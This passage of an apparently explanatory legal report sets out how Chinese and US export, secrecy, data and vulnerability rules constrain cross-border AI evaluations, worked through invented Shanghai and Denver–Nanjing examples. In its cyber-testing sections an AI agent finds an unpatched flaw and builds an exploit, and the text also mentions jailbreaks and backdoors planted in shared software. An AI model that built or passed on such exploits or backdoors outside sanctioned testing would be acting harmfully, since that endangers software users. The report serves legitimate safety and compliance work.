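These exemptions are part of the dual-use rules and do not apply to the technology catalogue, which would cover the team's cyber test code. The team could argue that free publication is not "trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation", but MOFCOM has not confirmed this. The October draft would help, since it would exempt AI technologies that have already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Because of the word "already", the exemption clearly protects someone who forwards a published paper, but less clearly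 protects the team that publishes restricted technology for the first time.

### How the authorities handled Manus

The best-known recent case concerns Manus, an AI agent that engineers in Beijing began developing. The company behind it then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, the company announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal that press reports valued at more than $2 billion.

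On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM spokesman He Yadong announced an assessment of whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with the rules on export control and technology transfer, according to Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). The Financial Times, as cited in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, reported that officials were looking at whether moving staff and technology to Singapore had required an export licence. This question matters to evaluators because engineers who move to another country take with them what they know about a company's private tests.

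OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that China's planning agency blocked the deal on 27 April in a one-line statement. The agency relied on the security review of foreign investment and gave no reasons. By August, Manus was separating from Meta to operate independently again.

Lawyers differ on how much technology export mattered in the Manus case. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, believes the transfer of Manus's algorithms and system design raised serious concerns under the export rules. Chambers is more cautious, because MOFCOM listed those rules only as something to assess and never announced that anyone had broken them. The cautious reading is better because nobody has shown publicly that Manus's technology falls under 086501X, and much of that entry covers only Chinese-language technology.

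The investment review also let the government stop the deal without settling that question. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that export controls carry more serious consequences, including criminal liability, but that heavy-handed use could damage China's business environment. The case is good evidence that officials consider where a technology was developed, even when a Singaporean company owns it, but it provides almost no guidance on whether a particular test method or transcript is restricted.

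The review used against Manus would not apply to a test method sent by email, because emailing it is not a foreign investment. But a Chinese laboratory that sets up a testing company abroad and gives it restricted test code would have to follow the technology catalogue. Rules on outbound investment have required this since 1 July 2026 when companies license technology, provide technical services or contribute technology in return for shares, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*.

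### What Chinese laboratories publish anyway

Despite these rules, Chinese researchers publish a lot of evaluation work. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities released C-Eval, a set of nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, but kept most of the answers private to prevent cheating. In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a report on frontier risks, including results from tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical misuse.

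The export lists restrict little of this. C-Eval's questions cover ordinary school and professional subjects, so it should be permissible to send even the private answers out of China. A report on dangerous capabilities can describe its tests and give scores without including a working protocol or a new technique for finding flaws. The Manus deal was very different because an American company was buying the technology and the people who understood it.

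According to JETRO, as of December 2025 MOFCOM had not published any penalties for exporting restricted technology without a permit, or any figures on permit applications. The absence of known penalties for publishing evaluations therefore offers researchers little reassurance, because they can't tell whether officials consider open evaluation work lawful or have never examined it.

A Shanghai team can reasonably publish scores, general methods and harmless question sets, as its neighbours do. It should be much more careful with code that finds unknown flaws, or with answers about making a toxin, and should ask MOFCOM before posting either.

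## Chinese state secrets, data rules and vulnerability rules

China's laws on state secrets, data and software flaws apply whether or not a team needs an export permit. They could therefore restrict a Shanghai team from sending its scores and general methods to Chicago, even though these may be on neither Chinese export list. The secrecy law is the hardest to work with because researchers often can't tell for themselves whether it covers what they have.

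### How information becomes a state secret

China's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have designated through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. The law names fields such as defence, diplomacy, the economy, and science and technology. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that the legislature revised the law in February 2024, effective 1 May, and kept the original definition.

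There are three levels of secrecy. The last column of the table applies to scientific secrets and comes from the 2015 secrecy rules for science and technology (*科学技术保密规定*).

| Level | Harm from a leak | Usual longest period | Agencies that may assign it | Who approves sharing it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial | The national science ministry, in exceptional cases only |
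| Highly secret | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city | The responsible central ministry |
| Secret | Some damage | 10 years | Central, provincial and city | The responsible central ministry or provincial department |

A private AI company or university laboratory has no power of its own to classify information. Agencies can delegate that power in writing, usually for up to five years, under *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the classification rules in force since May 2025. But even without delegation, an organisation working on something already secret must give the same classification level to anything it produces that summarises, compiles or adds detail to the secret.

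Classifiers work from lists that the national secrecy administration draws up, often with the ministry responsible for the field. For science and technology, the 2015 rules describe four kinds of harm that justify secrecy:

- weakening national defence or public security
- lowering China's international competitiveness in science and technology
- holding back long-term economic and social development
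- damaging China's reputation, rights or foreign relations.

The competitiveness test is very broad, and BIS's definition of controlled technology includes nothing like it. An evaluation might meet the test if it revealed why a Chinese model beats its rivals, for instance by exposing an unpublished training technique, but a score showing only that the model beats them probably would not.

Chinese officials are not allowed to classify science that is already public in China or abroad, or whose spread they cannot effectively control. The 2025 rules also forbid them to classify trade secrets as state secrets, so a company's ordinary test results should not become state secrets just because they are commercially valuable.

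The government presents these changes as a response to technology. In China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024), the secrecy administration says the rapid spread of digital technology has made secrets harder to manage. Officials quoted in China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024) say leaks and thefts have become more varied and better hidden.

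### What a researcher can know in advance

There are often clear signs that work is secret. A secret document should be marked with its secrecy level and how long it stays secret. The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), which implements the State Secrets Law, requires an agency that commissions secret work to set the secrecy level and sign a confidentiality agreement with the contractor. Research managers are supposed to consider secrecy at fixed points in a project, including its approval and final acceptance. A researcher who has seen none of these signs has good reason to think the work is not secret.

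That researcher still can't be certain, because the classification lists circulate only "within the relevant scope" and a list can itself be a state secret. An unlisted item can also qualify as a state secret. An organisation that produces one must protect it at once and propose a classification level to the secrecy authorities within 10 working days. The authorities then have another 10 to decide.

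Combining data can also create a secret. A database showing how every model used by Chinese ministries fails might be secret, even though one model's score on one test is harmless. The rules on combined data refer only to "a certain precision or scale", so outsiders can't tell where the threshold is.

Officials can also decide that material was secret after it has been shared. When investigators suspect a leak, the national or provincial secrecy administration has 30 days, which it can extend by another 30, to determine whether the material was secret and at what level. Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, judges can treat unmarked material as a state secret when punishing someone who unlawfully gave it to a foreign party, if that person knew or should have known that it concerned national security and interests.

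A team unsure whether material is secret can ask, but it has to treat the material as secret while it waits for an answer. Asking halfway through a joint test could therefore stop the exchange for about four weeks.

### Work secrets

The 2024 revision added a lower category, the work secret. This is information that a state body, or an organisation that handles state secrets, produces or obtains in its work. It isn't a state secret, but disclosing it would have "certain adverse effects". Each central state body draws up its own list of work secrets and files it with the secrecy administration. The people responsible for a serious leak face disciplinary action.

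Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* says the law does not clearly define work secrets. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* agrees that the term is ambiguous, but attributes this more to the ordinary Chinese practice of leaving detail to later rules than to a grab for power. The implementing regulations support this reading because they place the duties on state bodies and organisations that handle secrets. An independent laboratory is unlikely to create work secrets by testing a chatbot, but it could easily receive some if a ministry sends it draft testing criteria.

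Institutions may add their own restrictions. Yangtze University's secrecy rules (2016) require approval before anyone spreads "internal matters", which rank below state secrets. A science ministry standard for marking research reports likewise has a "restricted" level, below the three secrecy levels, for reports that contain know-how or sensitive information. A report with no secrecy level may therefore still need the university's approval before anyone shares it.

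### Secrecy in four kinds of evaluation

Suppose a ministry hires the Shanghai team to find out whether a chatbot leaks the ministry's secret files. Transcripts that reproduce those files have the same secrecy level as the files, and so does a finding that summarises them. A general method the team already used should stay unclassified, because it does not restate anything secret. The team should ask the ministry to confirm this in the contract before involving any foreign colleague, because secret science projects are not normally allowed to employ foreigners.

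It is harder to tell what is secret in military work. The Central Military Commission sets the scope of military secrets, and the 2015 science rules leave defence technology to other departments. A team testing a model for the armed forces can learn little from civilian rules, and would be wise to clear every part of the evaluation with the client before sharing it, including the score.

A company can normally decide whether to share unpublished results on its own model, subject to the export lists and the data rules. But results that exposed a weakness in a model that runs part of the power grid could plausibly meet the test of harm to public security, even if no agency had asked for them. This is an inference from the wording of the rules, and there is no published decision on a case like this.

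Chinese developers also produce evaluations for regulators. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company has to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The technical standard for these assessments calls for at least 2,000 test questions, plus 500 that the model should refuse to answer. The measures do not make the filing a state secret, and they require officials to protect any trade secrets in it. The company can probably share its own scores, but sharing the regulator's comments and unpublished criteria is riskier because an agency could treat them as work secrets.

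### Data rules for question sets and logs

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, sets up a "data classification and hierarchical protection system" (Yin, Deng and colleagues 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). The category that matters most for exports is "important data", which is data from certain fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. An organisation must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before sending such data abroad.

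Exam questions in Chinese are not important data, though a question set built from detailed maps of a city's water system might be. Since March 2024, an organisation has not had to seek an assessment for data as important data unless a government body has notified it that the data are important or has said so publicly. This helps researchers when officials have said nothing about their data, but the secrecy law offers no comparable assurance.

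Logs are more likely to cause trouble because they can contain personal information. Under the 2024 rules, most organisations count the people whose information they have sent abroad since 1 January:

- Below 100,000 people, with nothing sensitive, the organisation needs no filing.
- From 100,000 to 1 million people, or for sensitive information about fewer than 10,000, it needs a standard contract or a certification.
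- Above those numbers, it needs a security assessment.

Health information is sensitive, so including even one real user's description of an illness may be enough to require a contract. Small transfers also require the sender to inform the people whose data is shared and, where consent is the legal basis, to obtain separate consent. The Shanghai team can avoid most of these requirements by writing its own test conversations with invented users.

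An evaluation can send data abroad during the test, before any results are shared. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, cites a Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. A Chinese team that uses an American model to grade real users' conversations also sends those conversations abroad.

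Another provision of the Data Security Law, which could affect American partners, bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. If BIS asked the Shanghai team for records showing how it had used a licensed item, the team might need that approval before handing them over.

#### Genetic and publicly funded data

Biology tests occasionally use human genetic data, which China regulates separately. Foreign organisations may not collect Chinese human genetic resources in China or send them abroad. A Chinese institution that wants to give a foreign one genetic information must first report this to the health authorities and submit a backup copy. Some transfers, such as those of sequencing data from more than 500 people, also need a security review. The genome of a virus is not a human genetic resource, so these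 rules affect few tests of dangerous capabilities, though other biosecurity rules may apply.

The State Council's 2018 measures on scientific data affect more evaluators. They cover data from publicly funded research, which could include a benchmark and its transcripts. The measures make such data open by default, with exceptions for secrecy. But if a foreign journal requires the data behind a paper, the researchers must submit the data to their own institution before publication. For a harmless benchmark this is mostly paperwork, though it gives the institution a chance to object.

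### When an AI agent finds a software flaw

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. Their official aim is to standardise how people discover, report, repair and publish flaws, and to prevent security risks, according to The Hacker News (2021).

Suppose the Shanghai team tests its agent's hacking ability, and the agent finds an unknown flaw in an American company's router software. The team can tell the company, and HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* reproduces the article that "encourages" finders to do so. If the rules apply to the company's business in China, the company, as the product's provider, then has to report the flaw to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* confirms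 that this deadline applies to vendors. It would apply to the Shanghai team only if the flaw were in the team's own product.

In practice the ministry may expect more from people who find vulnerabilities than the text of the rules requires. In late 2021 Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source software package, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly told the ministry too. Alibaba belonged to the ministry's information-sharing scheme, so its duties may have been greater than a university's. Even so, a cautious team would report a flaw to the ministry and the vendor at the same time.

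China's vulnerability rules forbid giving undisclosed flaws to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's provider, so the team cannot tell its colleagues in Chicago. A British government institute that wanted to warn hospitals about the router would have to wait to hear from the vendor or for a public announcement. The American carve-out for vulnerability disclosure is broader because it also covers foreign bodies that coordinate repairs.

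Publishing early would not solve the problem, because researchers must not disclose details of a flaw before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to fix it, unless the ministry agrees. They must never publish tools for exploiting the flaw. If the agent's full transcript contains a working exploit, it could count as such a tool even after the flaw is fixed. It might also need a permit under catalogue entry 206404X.

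| What the Shanghai team wants to send | To the American vendor | To the Chicago team, before the flaw is public |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw | Yes | No |
| The part of the transcript that shows how to trigger it | Yes, subject to the export catalogue | No |
| A statement that the agent found one unknown flaw in a commercial product | Yes | Probably, if it gives no clue to the flaw |
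| The agent's overall score | Yes | Yes |

It is unsettled whether a jailbreak of a language model is also a "vulnerability" in a "network product". The drafters were thinking of ordinary software and hardware in 2021, but a chatbot is software, and a jailbreak defeats a security measure. A Chinese team that finds a jailbreak in a foreign model can safely report it to the developer under either reading, but sending it to another laboratory is riskier.

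Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule might let parts of the Chinese government stockpile flaws for use in attacks. An American vendor cannot rule this out, but it is still better off knowing about a flaw in its own product.

### Meetings and travel

Chinese secrecy law also regulates travel and meetings. Staff with access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and restrictions can continue for a period after they leave the job. They must report before meeting foreigners in China. Southwest Jiaotong University's *对外科技交流保密提醒制度* requires them to register before an exchange with foreign participants inside China and to sign a secrecy undertaking before an exchange abroad.

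The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, is the more serious concern for a visiting evaluator. Since the revision, espionage has included obtaining documents or data "related to national security and interests" for a foreign party, even if they are not state secrets. The definition also includes "any other espionage activity", according to Lexis China's translation, *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). State security officers can also inspect electronic devices with approval from a city-level agency.

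Asking a Shanghai laboratory about its published benchmark should be safe, but pressing its staff about unpublished weaknesses in models that the government uses could look like an attempt to obtain data the law protects. The law contains no exception for safety research, and visitors would be wise to leave unrelated transcripts at home. Winston & Strawn note that protection of state secrets now extends to Hong Kong, so holding the conversation there would not avoid the problem.

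#### The exit rules of September 2026

The State Council's rules on leaving and entering China, *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), took effect on 15 September 2026. They let the commerce ministry and other departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The rules set no maximum length for this ban, though bans for some other offences last from six months to three years. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing and say how to challenge it, but they may withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

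A researcher on the Shanghai team who emails restricted test code without a permit now risks an exit ban as well as the penalties in the export laws. The rules also affect hosts, since anyone who issues an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy and can be fined for a false one.

According to Xinhua, the official purpose is to regulate travel, protect travellers' rights and safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed foreign alarm and described the rules as a refinement of existing ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the security terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China applies them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to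 protect 'national security'* (2026)). Both views could be right, because the legal change is modest on paper but gives trade officials substantial power over individual engineers.

#### What is known about AI researchers

The travel limits that attract most attention are not in any published rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Bloomberg later reported that, from early 2026, top AI specialists at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel. In September, it reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, stresses that, according to the September report, this is not a complete ban and it is unclear whether it applies to every restricted person's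 family.

*中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) reports that China has long limited travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state companies, and has now extended those limits to private technology companies.

| Restriction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff with access to state secrets need approval to travel | Published law |
| Officials can bar people who break export or technology-trade rules from leaving | Published rules, with little record of use so far |
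| Some leading AI specialists at private companies need approval | Press reports based on unnamed sources |
| Some of their relatives need approval | Press reports based on unnamed sources |
| An ordinary AI evaluator needs approval to attend a safety workshop | Inference only, though an employer may require it |

A Chinese guest who cancels a trip to a meeting in Chicago may still be interested, because people under exit bans often find out only when they try to travel. An early invitation and a written agenda give guests something to show their employer, and a video link lets them take part without leaving China. The secrecy and export rules still apply to video calls.

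### How the two systems differ

American evaluators can usually determine for themselves whether export rules restrict their work by checking what the control lists cover and whether the information is open. Under Chinese secrecy law, the main question is whether an official has designated the information as secret, or would if asked, so evaluators in China may have to refer doubtful items to a higher authority.

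Publishing a method takes it out of the EAR, but in China, publishing a matter that should have been secret may be an offence. Chinese institutions that handle state secrets must review material before releasing it, so their researchers need clearance before they publish a method.

The contrast is not absolute. The American government can also classify research, treat nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment it is created, and send "is-informed" letters, which notify a company that a particular export needs a license. China, in turn, publishes its export lists. But most evaluators rarely encounter those American powers, whereas people at Chinese institutions with government contracts routinely work without being sure what will be designated a state secret.

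That uncertainty probably stops researchers from sharing some harmless findings abroad, since they risk prison if they share too much and usually face no penalty for withholding. Chinese law provides for disciplining officials who classify something they should not have, but only if the consequences are serious. A foreign laboratory's failure to receive a useful test result is unlikely to count as serious.

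## A two-way exchange worked through from start to finish

Consider an invented case. A non-profit in Denver and a civilian university laboratory in Nanjing both test language models on biology and hacking, and they want to know whether their tests agree. Each side has five things it could share:

- a draft paper on its methods
- its test code, including a module that sets an AI agent searching software for unknown flaws
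- 200 unpublished biology questions with answers, of which 15 describe steps peculiar to making a listed toxin
- logs in which the agent finds a flaw that the software's vendor has not yet fixed, then builds an exploit for it
- a table of scores.

When the plan becomes known, an institute in Beijing that is on the Entity List asks to join.

Everyone on the Denver team is a US person, so its members can talk freely among themselves. The project has no federal funding. None of the questions deals with military use, so the ITAR does not cover them. Screening turns up no weapons, military or intelligence work at the Nanjing laboratory, and the laboratory has never worked on anything secret. The Beijing institute's entry covers every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence.

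### What each side can send

| Part | Denver to Nanjing | Denver to the listed institute | Nanjing to Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft methods paper | Send now. The Nanjing researchers are co-authors and the team intends to publish it. | Publish first. The institute has no author on the paper. | Send now. It describes a general method that is on neither Chinese export list. |
| Test code, except the flaw-finding module | Send now. It is EAR99. | Publish first. The listing covers even EAR99 code until it is public. | Send now. It only poses questions and grades replies. |
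| Flaw-finding module | Send now. It searches for flaws and was not built to generate exploits. | Publish first. The listing covers it until it is public. | Seek a permit. The Chinese technology catalogue restricts technology for finding flaws. |
| 185 ordinary questions | Send now. They are EAR99 and the laboratory is not listed. | Do not send. The team wants to keep them private. | Send now. They contain no special knowledge about a listed agent. |
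| 15 sensitive questions | Seek a licence. The answers fall under 1E001. | Do not send. BIS would presumably refuse a licence. | Seek a permit. The answers fall under 1E301 of China's dual-use list. |
| Logs of the unpatched flaw | Publish first, once the vendor has fixed it. Until then the account of building the exploit needs a licence. | Publish first, once the vendor has fixed it. | Do not send. The flaw is undisclosed and Denver is not the vendor. |
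| Scores | Send now. Bare numbers teach nobody how to make anything. | Publish first. A bare score is probably not technology, but posting it removes the doubt. | Send now. The models are public products, and the scores reveal nothing about government systems. |

Both sides can send their draft paper. The Denver side relies on its plan to publish. The Nanjing side can't rely on that because Chinese law has no exemption for drafts, so whether it can send one depends on what the paper contains. The university must also clear everything the Nanjing side sends. The laboratory should ask the local commerce department whether it has to register the agreement, as exporters of unlisted technology normally do.

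The oddest result concerns the flaw-finding module. Denver can email its version on Monday, while Nanjing may wait nine weeks or more for a permit to send a program that does the same job. The easy solution is for both sides to use Denver's module, but if the Nanjing programmers improve it, they may need a Chinese permit to send the improvements back.

Swapping the 15 sensitive questions would require an application to each government, and either could refuse. Few joint tests are worth that trouble when there are other ways to get most of the information.

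Each side should first report the flaw in its log to the vendor. Both countries' laws allow this, though Nanjing may need a permit to include the agent's search technique. American law would also let Denver tell Nanjing how its agent found the flaw, since that information is EAR99. But doing so before the fix would burden the laboratory with an undisclosed flaw that it could not discuss with other foreigners and that the Chinese ministry might expect it to report. After the fix, Denver can publish its full log, while Nanjing can describe the flaw but must still leave out any working exploit.

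### The listed institute's request

BIS treats any transaction with a listed organisation as a red flag, but does not forbid all dealings. The institute could still join fundamental research, for example. But BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, specify that research is not fundamental if someone restricts publication of its results or methods. Denver wants to keep 185 questions private, and BIS could well see this as restricting publication of the methods.

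The safest approach is to run two projects, one open and one closed. In the open one, Denver posts its paper, code and a few dozen sample questions, and the institute downloads them, runs the test and publishes its own results. The institute can also send those results to Denver, subject to Chinese law. Only Denver and Nanjing take part in the closed project, which uses the private questions.

The closed project creates a risk inside China. Denver's questions remain subject to the EAR after they reach Nanjing, and BIS's *Part 734* defines a change of user within one foreign country as a transfer. The laboratory would need a BIS licence to give Denver's questions to the institute, even if the two were in the same building. The laboratory can share its own questions with the institute without a BIS licence, so it should keep the two sets in separate folders.

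Blending the sets is harder to assess. BIS generally does not regulate foreign technology if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, but anyone relying on this threshold must first file a report. An American question copied word for word into a Chinese file is probably still an American item.

The institute's people need checking too. BIS applies a listed university's restrictions to its employees, even those who also work elsewhere. It doesn't apply them to students, but it treats enrolment there as a red flag. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* also calls for review of guest lectures and postdoctoral posts that a listed organisation pays for directly. Showing unpublished source code to one of the institute's researchers during a visit to Denver could require a licence.

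### Four designs for the joint test

The teams can avoid most of the licensing by changing what they exchange.

Publishing before the meeting works well for the paper and the code, because once Denver has posted them, its staff can discuss them with anyone. Publishing the questions could make them less useful for research, since later models could train on them. The remaining American legal risk is that staff will discuss material the team has not posted. Nanjing takes a larger risk by publishing, and should ask the commerce ministry before it posts the flaw-finding module.

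The teams could also replace the 15 sensitive questions with proxies about a harmless organism. A model might succeed on the proxies but fail on the toxin questions, or the reverse. Each side can check for this at home by running several models on both the proxies and its own 15 questions, as the WMDP paper did with its private set, and then tell the other side only how closely the results matched. A specialist still has to read every proxy, in case one includes a controlled technique.

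If each side runs the shared test at home, no transcripts cross the border, but neither side can inspect the other's work, and a fault in one grader can look like a difference between two models. To help catch such faults, both sides first do a calibration run, in which they download and test the same open-weight model. If the Denver team reports 62% and the Nanjing team 48%, their procedures differ somewhere, and they should find out where before testing anything else. Legal trouble is most likely when a run fails and someone asks for help, because troubleshooting can involve unpublished details, and China counts technical services as a way of exporting technology.

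Exchanging only scores or pass marks carries the least legal risk, provided that the table doesn't reproduce the questions. It also loses the most scientific information, since nobody can see why a model failed. The loss is worse with small question sets because their scores are imprecise. A model that answers 9 of the 15 sensitive questions correctly scores 60%, but if the 15 are a random sample of such questions, its true ability could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. With 120 correct out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The recipient would therefore learn very little about that model from whether it met a 50% pass mark on the 15 questions.

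The best approach here combines several methods. The Denver team publishes the protocol and code, and both teams use proxies in place of the 15 questions. Each team calibrates on the open-weight model and runs the test at home, and the two then exchange scores for each subject. They can share the 185 ordinary questions directly. This approach needs no export licence or permit from either government, and the main loss is direct evidence about the toxin.

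### Which safety research rivals can best share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered the same problem in terms of national security. They began by noting that American and Chinese researchers already work together a great deal. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers.

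They considered four risks of cooperating with a rival:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other technology, such as the weaknesses of a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden backdoor in shared software.

They then assessed verification mechanisms, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations against these risks, and judged the first two less challenging than the others.

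Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used. Bucknall and colleagues rate them well because checking a claim need not reveal anything new. The two sides can agree in advance what an inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. A rival might still sabotage a jointly built mechanism, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying people to find flaws.

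Shared protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Drafting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know, and doesn't require access to a model. The political drawback is that governments and companies can use standards to favour themselves.

Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier because this work can require sensitive knowledge, and joint testing may give outsiders privileged access to models. Testers also develop ways to get the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a prompting technique and greatly improved models' results on many tasks. They see little risk in jointly developing benchmarks or testing for bias, and don't recommend avoiding evaluations altogether. Their ratings are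 reasoned judgements about risk, which the paper does not weigh against the benefits of each area.

Their view matches export law most closely on protocols. An exclusion in Part 734 could even let Denver draft one with the listed institute. Unpublished EAR99 technology is not subject to the EAR when someone releases it to develop a standard that the participants intend to publish. BIS's definition of a standard includes guidelines for common and repeated use, so a protocol for testing models plausibly qualifies, though BIS has not confirmed this. The exclusion would not cover the 15 toxin questions or an ordinary joint test labelled as a standard.

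The law is more restrictive for verification, one of the areas Bucknall and colleagues prefer. A verification mechanism built into AI chips could require detailed knowledge of the chips' design, which they recognise as sensitive. Unpublished technology for advanced chips is on the Commerce list, so an American engineer might need a licence to work on such a mechanism with a Chinese colleague.

By contrast, Denver can normally send Nanjing an unpublished prompting technique that gets better answers from a model, because the technique is EAR99, although it may help a rival more than a harmless biology answer would. Once the team publishes the technique, the EAR don't restrict it. A lawful exchange can therefore still be unwise, and the Denver team should ask both a lawyer and someone who understands model capabilities to review what it plans to send.

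### How exchanges go wrong

Most violations at universities seem to come from ignorance and poor procedures. BIS's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) reviews ten years of self-reported violations by academic institutions. At least twelve cases involved exports of chemicals, microorganisms or toxins, at least nine involved organisations on the Entity List, and at least nine involved releases of technology to foreign staff or students. Some universities screened recipients when they received an order but not again before shipping. None of the cases BIS describes concerned an AI evaluation, and the figures exclude unnoticed or unreported violations.

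A late confidentiality clause is easy to miss because it often arrives as routine paperwork. Suppose a company gives both teams free access to a model, then asks them to sign new terms a week before they publish. Warning signs include a phrase such as "prior written consent" or a publication date that keeps slipping. If the teams sign, their results lose the fundamental research exclusion while the restriction lasts, and the institute can no longer receive them. Denver should offer to let the company check the results only for information the company supplied.

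Informal replies after a talk are harder to control. A Denver researcher presents the published paper, and that evening someone from the institute emails to ask how the team stopped its grader from accepting vague answers. The researcher spends two minutes on a reply that includes an unpublished setting. Such exchanges often show up as emails that begin "as I mentioned earlier" or as private threads with no other team members copied in. A good habit is to add the answer to the public code repository first and then reply with the link.

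A shared drive can have the wrong members without anyone noticing. For example, Denver might reuse a folder from an earlier workshop, and a postdoc employed by the listed institute might still have access. The team can spot this if the folder's membership list is longer than the approved one. Access alone is not a release under the EAR, so the team should remove the account, save the access log and find out which files the postdoc opened. Permissions should go to named people, never to everyone who has a link.

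Staff can also make the mistake of refusing needlessly, although this carries no fine. They might decline to send the institute a link to a public paper, or turn its researchers away from an open webinar. IEEE, the engineering association, tells employees of listed organisations that they may submit papers, act as peer reviewers and take part in technical meetings open to any interested party. IEEE counts a meeting as open only if attendees are allowed to take notes. Denver could therefore hold an open session on its published methods and admit the institute's staff on the same terms as everyone else.

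### US penalties and the records to keep

The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the maximum civil penalty under the 2018 export control statute as $374,474 per violation. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction if that is more. If Denver sent the 15 questions to Nanjing in five emails without a licence, BIS could treat them as five violations, with a combined maximum of nearly $1.9 million. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) reports that wilful violations are crimes, with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

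The maximum civil penalty under the ITAR is about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction, according to testimony from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026). The department complained that its own fines were too low to deter violators. For the Energy Department's Part 810 nuclear rules, Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) gives a maximum of $127,973. Agencies normally raise these amounts every January, but they skipped 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the necessary price data, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains.

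Enforcement has become much tougher. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. The 2025 total includes $95 million from a single case against Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to listed organisations. A small non-profit that sends the wrong spreadsheet is a very different case, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that the government training that might prevent such mistakes has slowed.

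Since March 2026 the Justice Department has generally declined to prosecute companies that disclose a violation voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes how Extreme Networks did not get this treatment. The company disclosed sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer only when press coverage was imminent, and paid about $976,000 to settle. Because early reporting can make a large difference, if Denver discovers that it has sent something it shouldn't have, it should stop the exchange, preserve the evidence and call a lawyer the same day.

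BIS's *Part 762* requires exporters to keep notes, correspondence, contracts and other records of transactions subject to the EAR for five years after the export, any known re-export or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. The rule also covers negotiations, though an exporter can normally discard a preliminary inquiry that it turned down unless a prudent exporter would have thought the proposal likely to lead to a violation. If the institute asked for the private questions, Denver should therefore keep both the request and its refusal.

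For this exchange, a sensible file would contain:

- a copy of everything the team published, with the date and web address
- a short note on how the team classified each part, and which specialist it consulted
- the results and dates of every screening search
- the final version of each file sent, with the recipients' names
- membership lists and access logs for shared drives
- all agreements, including late amendments
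- any licences, and copies of Nanjing's permits and university clearances.

Denver should keep its own copies, because Chinese law may prevent the laboratory from handing records to American investigators. Once an agency has asked for a record, the team must not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years are up. A bill in the U.S. Congress would let the government seek civil fines for up to ten years after a violation, so keeping the whole file for ten years would be prudent.
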